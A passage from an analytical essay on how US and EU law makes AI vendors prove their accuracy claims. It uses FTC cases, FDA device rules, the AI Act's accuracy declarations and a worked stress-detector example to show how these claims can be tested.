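The FTC usually acts after customers have bought the product. Workado's disputed claims were on its website in October 2023, and the complaint came in April 2025. While the FTC was investigating Evolv, Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with the company, according to Government Technology.

Penalties for a first offence are also weak. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that if Cox Media Group had not settled, the FTC would have had to win an administrative case and then bring another in federal court to recover money. Penalties of up to $53,088 per violation apply once a company breaks a final order. Even a large judgment may bring in little money. Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about what its conversational software would earn them, agreed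 to an $18 million judgment in 2026. CFO Dive reports that its operators could not afford that amount and will pay $50,000, or about 0.3% of it.

The FTC Act doesn't cover some of the most important users. It covers businesses, so it doesn't apply to a police force that tells suspects its lie detector is accurate. It also leaves banks to other regulators, so First Horizon Bank's use of stress software would fall to them. The FTC can still act against the vendors. DLA Piper found that seven of the agency's eight most recent cases over AI claims, as of May 2026, involved marketing to other businesses, and Evolv's customers included public schools.

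Deception law also has a less obvious gap, because it protects the buyer, while the people harmed by a stress detector are mostly the buyer's staff. If a manager knows the scores are worthless and wants them as a pretext for discipline, the vendor hasn't deceived the buyer. The FTC's power over unfair practices can sometimes fill this gap. The agency barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, alleging that the company had failed to prevent harm to shoppers. But that power protects consumers, and employees would have trouble qualifying as consumers.

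Ferguson's approach doesn't solve the problem of vague claims such as "helps your team feel heard," which can't be broken down into error rates the way "zero bias" can. Fleischaker says the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body whose decisions are not binding, objects to claims of greater productivity that rest on users' impressions instead of measurements. A manager who likes the stress dashboard may sincerely report that it has reduced stress even if it hasn't.

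### Medical devices

Medical regulators have a longer history of demanding proof before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device based on its *intended use*, which it infers from labels, advertising and other statements. EU law determines an AI system's intended purpose in much the same way. An app that stores photographs of moles need not be a device, but it becomes one if its maker says it can identify skin cancer.

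The intended use also determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Most low-risk devices need no review before sale. A manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires scientific evidence that provides reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route.

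IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised by that route in 2018, shows how exact a medical claim can be. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in ten primary care practices and got usable results from 819 people. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% beforehand. The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

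The trial compared the software's results with expert graders' judgements, so it too measured agreement with labels. But the graders had better images than the software, and earlier research had linked their grading scale to patients' later loss of sight. Someone who disputes a grade can examine the eye again or wait to see whether the disease progresses. Emotion researchers have no comparable way to check a rater who labels a face "bored".

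Under the FDA's medical device regulations, a device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its manufacturer knows that doctors use it for something else. The EU's draft guidelines leave this question open. The FDA's rule makes sense where a trained doctor is responsible for the patient, but it would be a poor one for a chatbot provider that knows thousands of recruiters are ignoring its disclaimer.

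The system has two gaps that matter for AI. Most AI devices reach the market by showing equivalence to an earlier device, often without a new clinical trial, so weaknesses in the earlier evidence can persist. The FDA also doesn't enforce device requirements for low-risk "general wellness" products, and it counts stress management as a wellness purpose. A vendor who claims to diagnose an anxiety disorder needs medical evidence, but one who offers to help call-centre agents manage stress probably doesn't. The exemption is reasonable for a relaxation app that someone chooses to use, but it doesn't account for employers acting on a worker's stress score, because device law mainly covers harm to health.

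### Declared accuracy in the AI Act

The EU has adopted part of the medical model for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the accuracy users can expect, circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

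Under these duties, a provider cannot avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet about performance. A company that sells a hiring tool with no performance figures in its brochure will have to put some in the manual once the requirements apply in December 2027. A customer or authority can then test those figures.

Most providers of AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act will assess their own compliance, so their evidence will resemble the file an advertiser keeps to support its claims more than an application to the FDA. Providers of emotion recognition and other biometric systems may assess themselves only if they follow official standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the system.

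Neither article specifies what counts as a correct answer, so the uncertainty over how to score emotion detectors extends to other systems. This hardly matters for face matching, because two passport photographs either show the same person or they don't. But if a developer trains a hiring tool on a company's past decisions and reports 85% accuracy, the tool may only be predicting 85% of the old recruiters' choices, including their mistakes. If the vendor sells it as a way to find the best candidates, the declared accuracy is true but doesn't test the claim that persuaded the customer.

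Authorities have some legal basis for asking more of providers. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. If the purpose is to find good employees, agreement with past recruiters is a poor measure, and later job performance would be better. The Commission or the standards bodies could settle much of this by requiring each declaration to state who decided the correct answers and how. This would take one sentence in a manual. A border guard might think differently about a system described as "80% accurate at detecting fear" if the manual also said that paid viewers of video clips had decided which answers were correct.

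### Putting the burden on the developer

Even an accurate prediction may not justify a decision based on it. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examine systems that make decisions about individuals by using machine learning to predict their futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems to study, including tools for bail and child welfare.

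Developers usually justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues set out seven objections to those claims:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome measured may differ from the one that matters.
- The people assessed may differ from those in the training data.
- Some outcomes are inherently hard to predict.
- Performance may vary between groups.
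- People may be unable to contest the result.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

They find that these objections apply to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to show that deployment is not harmful, which in effect means presuming such systems illegitimate until somebody justifies them. They also supply questions that officials and the public can use to challenge a system.

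Proving a claimed ability is not always enough. A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years. The county could prove that the tool does this well, but that would not show that it identifies abused children, because foster placement partly reflects what officials decide. Even a correct forecast of abuse doesn't show whether it would be better to remove the child or help the parents.

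The main objection to the proposal is that human judgment also needs justifying. Judges and social workers make predictions too, often badly and with no published error rate, so a presumption against software could protect a worse human practice. The fair response is to compare the two, as the trials of predictive policing tried to do, and to let a developer overcome the presumption by showing that its software leads to better decisions, not just better forecasts. Requiring that evidence before the software is used seems justified where the state can take someone's child or freedom, but it would be excessive for software that recommends which customers should get a discount.

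US federal agencies already work under a milder version. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and assess its likely impact. It must then keep monitoring the system. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using systems that do not comply. If a vendor withholds its model and data, the agency must test the system another way, such as by submitting queries and examining the answers.

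These rules cover public bodies that the FTC cannot, and they place the burden on the organisation that will act on the result. They also require testing in the setting where the agency means to use the system, which might have caught Workado's problem with marketing copy. But the agency judges its own tests, and it may already have decided that it wants the system. Its chief AI officer can waive requirements, and limited pilots are exempt. The memorandum also does not cover national security systems, or state and local police, who do most predictive policing.

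### A stress detector taken through the steps

Suppose a vendor sells call centres software that it says "detects agent stress in real time with 90% accuracy". In the EU, an employer could not use it on staff however accurate it was, and the same will be true in California from January 2027. Elsewhere in the United States, deception law would require the vendor to have evidence for its claim.

The claim is clear enough to support a legal case. It is express and material and includes a number, so a vendor who made it without running any test would already have broken the law.

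The vendor then has to say whether "stress" means what an agent feels, a bodily response or a tone that listeners hear. Since the vendor has not defined the word, Ferguson's approach would require it to substantiate its claim under each meaning a reasonable employer might adopt, surely including what the agent feels.

Imagine that the vendor tests 1,000 short recordings. Listeners hear stress in 100 of them, and the agents themselves, asked in confidence straight after each recording, report stress in 200. The software flags 140 recordings. These invented results show how the two comparisons could differ:

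| Source of the correct answer | Recordings | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard stress | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Listeners heard none | 900 | 70 | 830 |
| Agents reported stress | 200 | 28 | 172 |
| Agents reported none | 800 | 112 | 688 |

The software agrees with listeners in (70 + 830) / 1,000 = 90% of cases, as advertised, but software that never flagged anyone would also score 90%. Still, the software does detect something, since it flags 70% of the recordings in which listeners heard stress and about 8% of the rest.

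The software flags 14% of stressed agents and 14% of unstressed ones, so a flag provides no information about how an agent feels. A flagged agent has a 28/140 = 20% chance of being stressed, the same as any other agent. Yet the software matches the agents' own reports in (28 + 688) / 1,000 = 71.6% of cases, which many buyers would consider respectable.

The example is extreme but not fanciful, since El-Tawil and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests on monologues.

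What the vendor may declare depends on which law applies. The EU permits using the software to monitor callers, so the vendor could sell the same product for that purpose and truthfully declare under Article 15 that it is 90% accurate, measured against trained listeners' judgments. That would satisfy the duty to declare accuracy unless an authority insisted on a measure suited to the software's purpose. American law would be harder to satisfy, because customers bought a stress detector and the evidence shows only that the software detects voices that sound stressed. The vendor could fix this by changing the advertisement to "flags calls in which listeners would hear stress", which is accurate but would make the software much harder to sell.

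Monitoring would do little to correct a mistake at this stage. A missed knife may turn up later, and a missed eye disease gets worse, but there is no record of the error when the software wrongly labels an agent stressed. The vendor could therefore monitor the product for years and learn only that it still agreed with listeners. To learn more, the vendor would have to keep asking agents how they feel. Agents may not answer honestly if they think their manager will see their answers, so someone independent should collect them.

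If the agents' answers are reliable enough to test the software, an employer might also ask why it needs the software. The employer would learn more about stress in the call centre from an occasional confidential survey, though not which agents were stressed at a particular moment.

### The costs of proof

Small companies will find it harder than large ones to afford proof, though the burden varies greatly. Testing Workado's claim might have taken a few hundred texts, whereas the IDx-DR trial needed patients, clinics and expert graders. The FTC takes the cost of evidence into account, and the AI Act allows small firms to file simplified documentation. A start-up that can't afford any test can still sell its product without quoting an accuracy figure, at least outside the high-risk uses. It would be wrong to excuse small firms from proof where their product can deprive someone of a job, since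 a rejected applicant is no better off when the vendor is small.

A more serious problem is that sellers choose their own tests. A seller can try ten collections of recordings and report the best result. Publishing the test plan beforehand helps, but a shared independent test is better. NIST's face recognition tests let the FTC check IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate without arranging a trial, and they give small firms a cheap way to prove their claims. A government could pay for similar tests of CV screening or AI-text detection. Doing the same for stress detection would be hard until researchers agree on what the correct answers are.

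Companies may also respond by claiming less. Often that is the purpose of the law, as when a vendor replaces "detects all weapons" with a list of the weapons its scanner finds. But a company may also remove useful information, such as how its software performs for different groups, to avoid publishing a figure that could prove false. Compulsory declarations under Article 13 are the best answer, though a provider could still declare a modest accuracy and argue that it is "appropriate", since the Act sets no numerical threshold for that word.

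Requiring developers to prove their claims doesn't directly help regulators address abilities that nobody claims, such as a frontier model's potential to help with weapons. The requirement can still apply to what developers say about safety. If a developer says its filters block dangerous biology questions, it is making a factual claim about performance, and the FTC could ask what evidence it had at the time. Anthropic has disclosed that it left such filters off for millions of contractor chats, so the question is worth asking. A developer could protect itself by saying nothing about its safeguards, but California's S.B. 53 already prevents the largest developers from doing so, because it requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it.
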